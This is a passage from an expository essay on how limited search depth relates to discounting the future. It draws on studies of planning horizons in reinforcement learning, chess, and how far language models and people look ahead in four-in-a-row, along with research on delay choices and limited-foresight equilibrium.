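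Breadth is better than depth mainly when good options are rare and the agent can make few inspections. If only one option in 100 is good, the agent with six inspections gains 0.049 by using them all on the first step and 0.039 by looking two steps ahead. The difference is small, and Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote found that, in general, choosing breadth over depth brings little benefit even where breadth is best.

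They also tested agents that discount later rewards by a factor γ per step. With γ above 0.9, planning deeply and narrowly was still best, but with much stronger discounting it was better to compare many first steps. At γ = 0.5, for instance, rewards beyond the second step hardly matter, so inspecting them is mostly wasted effort. Discounting can therefore lead to a short search, whereas Tyler treats limited search as the cause of discounting.

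Deep, narrow planning works well in the model because the agent collects rewards all along its route. In chess, only the final result counts, and there is an opponent. A traveller who overlooks a city has a slightly worse holiday, but a chess player who overlooks one reply can lose the game. Narrow planning is therefore riskier in chess than in the model.

### Planning less far with an unreliable model

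A chess program can compute exactly which position follows from each move. An agent that learns from experience how its surroundings work can be wrong about what its actions will do. For example, if it tries an action twice and reaches a rich area both times by luck, it may conclude that the action always leads there and base a long plan on that conclusion.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, show that such an agent may act better if it doesn't plan as far ahead. They use two discount factors. One, written γ₀ here, is part of the task and is used to measure how well the agent does. The other, γ, is a setting of the planner and can be lower than γ₀. A factor of γ corresponds to a horizon of about 1 / (1 − γ) steps, so 0.99 means 100 steps and 0.5 means two.

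They prove that planning with γ and a learned model costs the agent at most

R(γ₀ − γ) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2SAN/f) / 2n)

compared with the best possible actions. R is the largest reward in one step, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and n is how often the agent has tried each action in each state. N is the number of policies that could be optimal with this γ, where a policy is a complete rule for what to do in each state. The bound fails with a probability of at most f.

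The first term is the loss from neglecting later rewards. It shrinks as γ rises and disappears when γ equals γ₀. The second is the loss from errors in the model, which grows with γ and shrinks as the agent collects more data. The best horizon is therefore usually intermediate, and it gets longer with more data.

N grows with γ because a far-sighted planner has more policies to choose from. At γ = 0 the only policy that can be optimal is to take the largest immediate reward. With ten states and two actions there are 1,024 policies, and at least 256 of them can be optimal when γ is close enough to 1. The more policies the planner compares, the more likely it is to overfit, which means choosing a policy that looks best only because of chance features of the data.

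The bound is too loose to use for choosing a horizon. If γ₀ is 0.99 and the largest reward is 1, no agent can collect more than 100 in total, yet at γ = 0.9 the bound's first term alone is 90. The experiments give a better idea of the size of the effect.

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions. For each problem, they produced data sets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 random walks of ten steps each. A planner learned a model from each data set, computed the best policy for each of a range of discount factors γ, and applied these policies to the true problem, where the discount factor γ₀ was 0.99. On average, the best γ rose with the amount of data but stayed below 0.65 even with 50 walks, which gives a horizon of about three steps, compared with 100 steps for γ₀.

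The agents in this experiment had plenty of computation but lacked data. A second experiment limited computation instead, so it is closer to Tyler's claim. UCT had an accurate model of a task in which a robot searches a map for valuable rocks, but it could simulate only 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 lines of action before each step. At each limit, an intermediate planning depth earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations. UCT's value estimates were unreliable because they came from small samples, and this had the same effect as an inaccurate model.

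The short horizon in these experiments is only a setting that the agent can change as it learns. Jiang and colleagues had the planner choose γ by testing its policies on held-out data. This worked nearly as well as the best fixed γ at every amount of data. Tyler's warning against building discounting into an agent's goals therefore doesn't apply here.

Gabaix and Laibson's agent allows for its errors by moving each forecast towards a prior. Jiang and colleagues' planner treats its model as accurate, and a shorter horizon partly corrects for the model's errors. When the model is accurate, the only benefit of a short horizon is that it saves computation, and the resulting loss in performance depends on the problem. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, identify features of the rewards and of how actions change the state that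 limit this loss. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the type of problem used in these studies, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

### Giving a shallow planner a different reward

A designer can also keep the search short and change the agent's rewards. Suppose a robot plans two steps ahead and can collect either 1 point one step to its right or 10 points five steps to its left. It goes right because the 10 points are beyond its search. The designer then adds a point for every step left and subtracts one for every step right, so that the robot can't gain points by pacing back and forth. Two steps left now earn 2 points, while stepping right to collect the 1 point earns a net of zero, so the robot goes left and eventually reaches the 10 points.

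Jonathan Sorg, Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis argue that designers should choose an agent's reward to suit its limits, even if that reward differs from their own goal. The designer in the example still cares only about the original points, and the robot collects more of them by pursuing a different reward. Shannon's points for pawn structure similarly reward a program now for something that will help it later. An agent with a short search can therefore act as if it were far-sighted, provided somebody knows which early signs point to later gains.

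### When thinking itself reduces the payoff

So far the agents have had a fixed budget. Fortnow and Santhanam (2009), in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, instead let players think as long as they like but multiply their payoffs by

(1 − δ)^t

where t is the number of computing steps a player takes before acting. The number δ depends on the computer. If a payoff halves with every second of thought, δ is roughly one in a million for a computer that performs a million operations per second. It is a million times smaller for a computer that is a million times faster. Fortnow and Santhanam call the player with the faster computer effectively more patient, although both players care equally about a second of real time.

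Fortnow and Santhanam's main example is a game in which Alice names a whole number and Bob tries to find its prime factors. The winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1. In standard game theory Bob always wins, because every number has prime factors and the theory ignores how long he may take to find them. But if his payoff halves every second and he needs more than a second, a win is worth less than 1 to him, so he does better to give up at once. In an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Fortnow and Santhanam prove that if factoring is hard for typical numbers of some easily generated kind, the game has an equilibrium in which Alice wins. If factoring is easy, Bob wins in every equilibrium.

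The same rule can limit how far a player searches. Suppose a payoff halves with every 1,000 positions examined. If the player considers three moves per position, a five-ply search reduces the payoff by 22 percent, a six-ply search by 53 percent and a seven-ply search by 90 percent. At 1.5 moves per position, a ten-ply search reduces it by only 11 percent. A player who considers three moves will therefore rarely search beyond five or six plies, even though deeper search is allowed.

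This is a real discount, but it applies to time spent thinking, not to the delay before a reward. If the player recognises a sacrifice immediately, the sacrifice is worth the same whether the reward comes at ply 7 or ply 19. A distant reward loses value only if it takes longer to find. Here discounting limits computation, which is the reverse of Tyler's claim that limited computation leads to discounting.

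### How far ahead do language models plan?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can compare how far they look ahead with how much they use what they find. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 models play each other at four-in-a-row. Players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a line wins.

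The full reasoning was available for 14 of the models, and another language model converted it into almost 9,700 game trees. In a check against trees made by hand, the converted trees had the correct depth in 98.6 percent of cases. The 14 models' average search depths ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies. Earlier research estimated that human players of the same game look four to six plies ahead, but inferred this from their moves, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

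Models that considered more first moves won more often. Once Chen and colleagues accounted for this, looking deeper made no measurable difference. They then tried several ways of predicting each model's move from its tree. One method used minimax to pass values back from the deepest positions, and another looked only at the positions directly after the model's own move. The method that looked only one move ahead was more accurate for every model tested. When only one of the two was right, it was this method in 1,236 cases and minimax in 512.

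Chen and colleagues used a third method to estimate, from the models' moves, the weight given to deeper positions. This weight was near zero for every model. By this measure, the models discounted the future almost completely, although their task was to win and a late win was worth just as much as an early one.

The researchers also edited the reasoning of three models and had them choose again. When they removed the final decision and everything about the chosen move, the models changed their move in 32 to 60 percent of cases. When they put back only the passages about that move and its immediate consequences, the figure fell to between 2.5 and 4.5 percent. Restoring the deeper analysis lowered it by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

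The models may still have looked further ahead than these results suggest. The evaluation that Chen and colleagues fitted counts threats, such as three in a row with the fourth square open, so it already reflects what could happen over the next few plies. A network can also calculate later moves without writing them down, as Leela's does. Most of the 14 models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

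Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why the models ignored their own analysis, but did not test which is right. The models may be unable to carry values back through a long text, or they may have learned to judge moves by obvious threats. They may also predict later positions so unreliably that ignoring them is sensible, as in the experiments with learned models. Chen and colleagues add that the models had little reason to leave out analysis they weren't going to use. A player in Fortnow and Santhanam's model would have skipped it, because every step of thought lowers the payoff.

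## Do people who plan with limited effort behave the same way?

Most people think silently, so researchers can't read their analysis as they can a language model's. To find out how far people look ahead in four-in-a-row, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues wrote a program that plays as people do and adjusted it to match each participant's moves (*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, 2023).

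The program scores a position by counting certain patterns of pieces. It searches further along whichever line looks best so far and drops moves that score poorly. To imitate human mistakes, it adds random errors to its scores and sometimes fails to count a pattern. A player's planning depth is the length of the best line the fitted program has found when its search stops.

When 40 people played each other, the program predicted 41 percent of the moves that the researchers had not used to fit it. In a smaller eye-tracking experiment, its search tended to visit the same squares the players looked at.

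This fitting produced the estimate that people look four to six plies ahead in this game, which is further than players themselves report and further than some earlier studies found. Van Opheusden and colleagues give two reasons for caution. The random errors add up along each line, so the program's plan is firm only for the first few moves. The program also often keeps searching after its choice is settled, and when the researchers made it stop earlier, the estimates fell. For unfamiliar games, *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* proposes that people search less deeply, and it represents experts with a version of this program that searches to a depth of about five.

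### What practice and extra time change

Estimates of how players differ in planning depth are more reliable than estimates of the depth itself. In one experiment, 30 people played five sessions and gained about 90 rating points. Their planning depth rose by about one ply, although they also played faster. An estimated 36 of the points came from deeper planning and 46 from overlooking fewer patterns. The weights that people gave to the patterns did not improve. Among 1,000 users of a phone version, depth rose by almost one ply over 100 games, and the weights also improved.

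In another experiment, players had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With 20 seconds they looked about 0.6 plies further ahead than with 5, but they played no better. The fitted program suggests that they also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled the benefit.

People in these experiments planned only a short way ahead, and those with more time or skill looked further, which supports the first step of Tyler's argument. The experiments give no evidence of a time preference, because a late win counted as much as an early one. The program's errors grow with distance, like the forecast errors of Gabaix and Laibson's agent, but the program does not adjust its estimates for those errors, so it does not discount later positions.

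A program with a fixed search depth looks equally far ahead whether or not the extra plies matter. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) analysed over 12 million Lichess games to see whether people use their time more selectively. For each position, they compared the move Stockfish prefers at depth 1 with the best move found by a depth-15 search. They measured the benefit of thinking as the difference in the player's chance of winning between the two moves.

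In one example, the depth-1 search takes a pawn with Black's queen, which leaves Black's king undefended and lets White sacrifice a rook and force mate. The deeper search offers to exchange queens instead. A player in this position gains a lot by looking further ahead.

People spent longer on positions where thinking could raise their chance of winning. In ten-minute games, a move took about 6.7 seconds longer on average when thinking could raise that chance by 40 percentage points than when it could not raise it at all. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds. Stronger players matched their time to the benefit slightly more closely.

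Players cannot know how much thinking will help until they have done it, so Russek and colleagues also estimated how much a player could expect to gain, given how uncertain the first impression of each leading move was. This estimate predicted thinking times better than the actual benefit did. Players thought longer when several moves might turn out best, even when their first impression was right.

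Time measures depth only indirectly, and Stockfish at depth 1 only approximates a person's first impression. But the result suggests that people's limited planning is flexible, and that someone with little time can spend most of it on positions where a shallow search would lead to the worst mistakes.

Extra time also improved play in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, a study by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues. They examined two positions that many Lichess players had reached, with over 12,000 moves from each. In one, a deeper search could raise the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points, and in the other it made no difference. Players in slower games chose better moves only in the first position, and weaker players improved most. Two positions are too few to tell how general this is, but they show why extra time may help in one task and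 not in another.

### Stopping the search at a large loss

Four-in-a-row has no sacrifices, because players never lose a piece. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (2012), Huys, Eshel and colleagues gave people a task in which they sometimes had to accept a loss to reach a larger gain.

The 46 volunteers learned to navigate six boxes on a screen. From each box, two buttons led to two other boxes, and each step won or lost a fixed sum. Most steps won or lost 20 pence, but the best step won 140 pence. The worst steps cost 70 pence in the first group, 100 in the second and 140 in the third. In each round, the volunteers started in a random box and tried to earn as much as possible in a set number of steps, from two to eight.

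One three-step route began with the large loss, then lost 20 pence and then won 140. The best route without a large loss cost 20 pence overall. In the group whose large loss was 70 pence, the first route earned 50 pence overall, and people were willing to take it when they had only those three steps to plan. When the same three steps came at the end of a five-step problem, they tended to avoid the large loss and so missed the gain.

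Huys and colleagues explain this with a search that may stop at any step. If it stops with probability p after each step and counts everything beyond as zero, an outcome k steps after the first gets an average weight of

(1 − p)^k

If a person's search is equally likely to stop at each step, the person discounts future rewards exponentially, even without preferring earlier rewards. But a model with a separate stopping probability after large losses fit the volunteers' choices better than a model with a single probability. In the better model, 40 of the 46 volunteers were more likely to stop searching after a large loss.

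The next table applies this to the three-step route, with values in pence. The search stops 10 percent of the time after an ordinary step and 40 percent after a large loss, percentages chosen only for illustration. With these figures, the route without a large loss seems worth −18.2 pence.

| Large loss | True total | Value with 10% stopping everywhere | Value with 40% stopping after the large loss |
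|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | +50 | +25.4 | −6.4 |
| 100 | +20 | −4.6 | −36.4 |
| 140 | −20 | −44.6 | −76.4 |

When the better route includes a loss of 100 pence, someone who has a 10 percent chance of no longer looking ahead at every step still takes it, but someone who is more likely to stop looking ahead after a large loss refuses it, even though the 140 pence gain is equally far away for both. When the loss is 70 pence, both take the route.

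A larger loss therefore counts more against the route, and it can also keep the person from considering what comes next. People readily accepted small losses. Over 90 percent of the time, they took a step that cost 20 pence when it led to the 140-pence gain. In problems of four or five steps, they were also more likely to find the best route if its large loss came in the first half.

A fixed-depth chess program searches equally far whether it loses a pawn or a queen. The volunteers were more like Stockfish, which cut short the line with Shirov's bishop move because it began badly. Stopping early cost the 140-pence group nothing, because a route without the large loss was always equally good. The other two groups stopped after large losses just as readily, even though it cost them money.

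Huys and colleagues also checked whether a dislike of losses alone could explain the volunteers' choices. The volunteers treated a large loss as about 1.4 times as bad as an equal gain was good, but accounting for this did not remove the evidence that they stopped searching. The best version of the model, which also allowed for an attraction to boxes that had paid off before, matched 91 percent of their choices, compared with 77 percent for a search that always reached the end.

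The volunteers planned only a short way ahead, which made them act as if they discounted the future. A pure preference for earlier rewards is an unlikely explanation, because they received all their winnings at the end of the task, whichever step had earned them.

### Choosing between earlier and later money

When people choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, they can see both sums and both dates, so they can't miss the later reward by searching too few steps ahead. But they may still struggle to work out what a delayed sum is worth to them.

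In *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2023), the economists Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Ryan Oprea separated this difficulty from the delay. Besides the usual choices, they gave people problems that required similar calculations but involved no waiting. The hyperbolic pattern appeared almost unchanged in these problems. It was stronger among people who were unsure of their answers or chose inconsistently.

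A made-up example shows how a hard calculation can produce this pattern. Suppose $100 shrinks by 4 percent at each step, and someone unsure of the arithmetic answers halfway between the correct value and $50.

| Steps | Correct value | Answer | Shrinkage per step implied by the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $96 | $73 | 27% |
| 12 | $61 | $56 | 4.8% |
| 48 | $14 | $32 | 2.3% |

The implied discount rate falls steeply with the number of steps, as it did in Thaler's survey, even though nobody here is waiting for anything. Enke, Graeber and Oprea's result is therefore evidence of as-if discounting. It doesn't rule out a pure time preference, because someone who really discounts at a constant rate could make the same mistakes and appear to discount hyperbolically.

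If mental limits make people impatient, then giving them something else to think about should make them more impatient. The evidence is mixed. In 2003, the psychologist John Hinson and colleagues reported that people discounted delayed money more steeply while holding other information in memory. Ana Franco-Watkins and colleagues reanalysed the data three years later and argued that the extra load had made the answers more random.

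Random answers can look like impatience. If people normally choose the later sum 80 percent of the time, and cognitive load makes them guess on half of the questions, the share falls to 65 percent even though their preferences have not changed. Guessing can also make people look more patient. If they normally choose the later sum 20 percent of the time, the same amount of guessing raises the share to 35 percent. Researchers studying cognitive load therefore have to measure how consistent the choices are before counting a change as discounting of any kind.

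People who are used to planning ahead may also be more willing to wait for a larger sum. In *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players*, Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić (2025) compared 25 strong Argentine chess players with 25 psychology students in Buenos Aires. The chess players chose the later, larger sum 49 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the students. In one question, they chose between $3,400 this month and $3,800 next month, a gain of about 12 percent.

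The chess players also solved 98 percent of the problems in a planning puzzle, compared with 72 percent for the students, and did better on questions where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. This fits the idea that better planners are more patient, but patient people may also be more likely to become strong chess players. The study used only three questions about delayed money and did not follow anyone over time. It cannot show whether the difference came from foresight, from easier calculation or from a weaker preference for the present.

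### Looking a short way ahead, but correctly

People often face the same kind of decision many times and learn what tends to happen next. The economist Philippe Jehiel's theory of limited-foresight equilibrium assumes this kind of learning. Its players forecast only the next few moves, including their own, but experience has made those forecasts correct.

Jehiel (2003), in *Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Learning*, illustrates the idea with one person who can forecast one step beyond the current choice. At first, the person can stop and receive 1, or continue and receive nothing yet. Continuing leads to a choice between two options:

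- Option A pays 2 immediately, but the best possible last step then loses 1/2, for a total of 1.5.
- Option B pays nothing immediately, but the last step can then pay 2. A wrong last step would lose 1.

Someone who plans like a simple game program sees the 2 from option A and continues, intending to take A. At the next choice, they can also see the last step, and B now looks better than A. They abandon their plan and take B instead, which makes them time-inconsistent.

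Jehiel argues that this cannot last if the person faces the problem repeatedly, because they will notice that they never take A. In his equilibrium, the person knows from experience that continuing leads to B, without knowing why. The last step is still beyond their foresight, so they give its two possible results equal weight:

0 + 0 + (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5

This is less than 1, so they stop.

| How the person plans | First choice | Total received |
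|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, expecting to keep to the plan | Continue | 2 |
| One step ahead, with a correct forecast of their own next choice | Stop | 1 |
| All the way to the end | Continue | 2 |

In this case, the correct forecast makes the planner consistent but worse off, because a planner with the wrong forecast continues for a bad reason and then finds something better. With other payoffs, the same mistake could lead to a loss.

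The refusal to continue comes from short planning, but it looks like impatience because the person takes 1 now instead of 2 later. Jehiel and Lilico (2010), in *Smoking today and stopping tomorrow*, use limited foresight to explain why people may smoke when young and quit later. In their account, young people have a short horizon, and foresight improves with age. Someone whose pure time preference weakened with age might behave the same way, so we cannot tell from the pattern alone which explanation is right.

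When other people are involved, more foresight can also make a player worse off. Jehiel gives an example in which two players take turns, and each choice stands until that player's next turn. The table shows their payoffs each turn, with player 1's first.

| | Player 2 chooses L | Player 2 chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses U | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1 chooses D | 3, 5 | 1, 6 |

Player 2 looks one turn beyond the current one. If player 1 considers only the current turn, they answer R with U, which earns them 2, rather than D, which earns them 1. Player 2 foresees that switching to R against D would earn 6 and then 2, while staying with L would earn 5 on both turns. Player 2 therefore stays with L, and player 1 earns 3 every turn.

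A far-sighted player 1 would not answer R with U. They expect player 2 to return to L next turn whatever they do, so D earns 1 and then 3, while U earns 2 and then 1. Since R no longer provokes a switch to U, player 2 can choose R every other time. Player 1's average falls from 3 to 2, even though their forecasts are correct and they do not discount the future.

The loss here comes from the other player taking advantage of player 1's patience, rather than from evaluation errors as in game-tree pathology. This is harder to do in chess, because one player's gain is the other's loss. Jehiel notes that in such games, perfect foresight cannot leave a player worse off than limited foresight would if the opponent also has perfect foresight. The argument no longer holds against an opponent with limited foresight.
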